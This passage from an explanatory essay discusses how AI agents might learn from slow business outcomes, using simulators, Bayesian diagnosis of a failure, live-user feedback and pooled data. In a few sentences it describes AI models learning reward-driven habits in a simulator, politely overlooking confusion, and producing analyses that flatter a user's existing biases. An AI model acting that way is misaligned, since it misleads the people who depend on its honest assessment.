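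Suppose half of the company's ideas raise the closing rate by 2 points and half lower it by 2 points, and the simulator identifies the better approach 70% of the time. That is nearly as accurate as the company's real three-month test of 600 leads, which was right 74% of the time. If their errors are independent and both show that an idea raises the closing rate, there is an 87% chance that it does. The company could therefore use the simulator to decide which ideas to test on real leads.

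Training an agent for a long time on the simulator alone is risky. If simulated buyers never tire of emails, for example, the agent will learn to send too many, and more simulated sales will only strengthen the habit. The company could compare simulated buyers with real ones on quick reactions such as replies and complaints, but it would need real sales that have closed to check whether both groups sign contracts for the same reasons.

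### Learning from an explanation of one failure

A person can learn a lot from a single failure by working out why it happened. Suppose a founder's first company fails because too few customers stayed. A training method that used only the outcome would learn only from a single reward of zero. The founder also has emails, usage records and general knowledge of how customers behave, which she can use to compare possible causes.

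Say she begins by thinking it equally likely that the price was too high or that few people needed the product. The evidence might change her mind as follows:

| What she finds | How likely if the price was too high | How likely if few people needed it | Resulting chance that price was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers say it cost too much | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Most customers stopped using it within a week | 10% | 60% | 14% |

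Customers' complaints about price hardly help explain the failure, because people who don't need a product may also complain about its price. Usage records are far more informative. If the founder has both complaints and usage records, and they are independent given the cause, the chance that price caused the failure is 18%. A founder who listened only to the complaints might have cut the price of her next product and failed again for the same reason.

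An AI agent could reason in the same way about a lost deal, and language models have been trained on a lot of text about why businesses fail. But the percentages in the two middle columns come from what the founder already believes about customers, and if those beliefs are wrong, her conclusion will be too, however carefully she reasons. Reed doubts that models can learn enough of this background knowledge from text alone. He points out that they have been trained on plenty of advice about raising money or playing board games, but on few step-by-step records of people doing it, and that training on advice rewards models for saying what sounds good rather than doing what wins.

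Explanations can still solve problems that more data cannot. In another thread under Carlsmith's essay, a commenter describes looking up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and finding two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would have produced the same two numbers. The commenter thinks one experiment relied on a hidden, mistaken assumption about what it was measuring. Similarly, someone who knew how the agent chose its leads might have guessed that lead strength explained the apparent benefit of demonstrations, which more sales records would never have revealed.

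Carlsmith replies that if an AI suggested such an explanation, people could probably test it. The commenter is more worried about explanations the AI fails to suggest. A person can usually check whether a flaw that a model points out in an analysis is real, but has nothing to check when the model finds none, and the commenter has already seen models politely overlook serious confusion. Carlsmith himself describes an AI whose plans appeal to the biases of the person asking for them. A sales manager who blames lost deals on price could easily get a fluent analysis that agrees with her.

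One protection against a wrong explanation is to test a new prediction from it before acting on it. If the founder thinks the price was too high, she can offer the product at half price to a random half of the customers who left and see whether more of them return than of the other half. She would know within weeks, without starting another company. An agent could likewise run several quick experiments to test explanations for one delayed failure. This works less well when the suspected cause is slow or rare, such as a loss of trust in the company after a change of owner.

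### Learning from live users

Cursor's training of Composer, described earlier, is a favourable case of learning from deployment because users react quickly. Most of the difficulties with crediting sales are much smaller here. Users are usually reacting to an edit they have just seen, other people have had little time to influence their reaction, and there are enough users to compare two versions in a randomised test. The developers also don't need to simulate users, because they can learn from real ones.

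Composer learns from users' early responses to its work. Cursor tracks, for example, whether an edit remains in the code, but a programmer may keep an edit that causes a failure months later or helps build a product nobody buys. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user returns. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. They are adapting their training for these longer tasks but haven't yet reported results.

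Neither they nor Barber and Denain describe training an agent on outcomes that take months. Spotify's podcast recommender, described earlier, learned from 60 days of listening, but it didn't carry out long tasks, and part of its reward arrived every day.

Running many copies of an agent would help with the shortage of outcomes. The commenter on Patel's essay suggests that a group of AI systems might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill and still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies could collect the data. If 1,000 companies like the one in the example used the same sales agent and shared their results, they would have 200,000 leads a month. They could enrol enough leads to test the 2-point follow-up rule in under two days, whereas a single company would take five years. They would still have to randomise the choice and wait six months for the deals to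 close or fail.

Pooling helps less with skills that only one workplace needs. Patel's example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that image recognition would be easy to train. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own, so building a training process for each wouldn't be worthwhile. He thinks agents will eventually learn such skills on the job, as people do, but that reaching a human level may take another five to ten years.

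Agents can't learn some skills by pooling the experience of many copies, even in principle. The commenter's example is winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies of an agent to fight 1,000 different wars. A company deciding whether to merge with its largest rival has much the same problem. Its agent could study past mergers, simulate this one and reason about the likely consequences, but it would see only one real outcome, years later.
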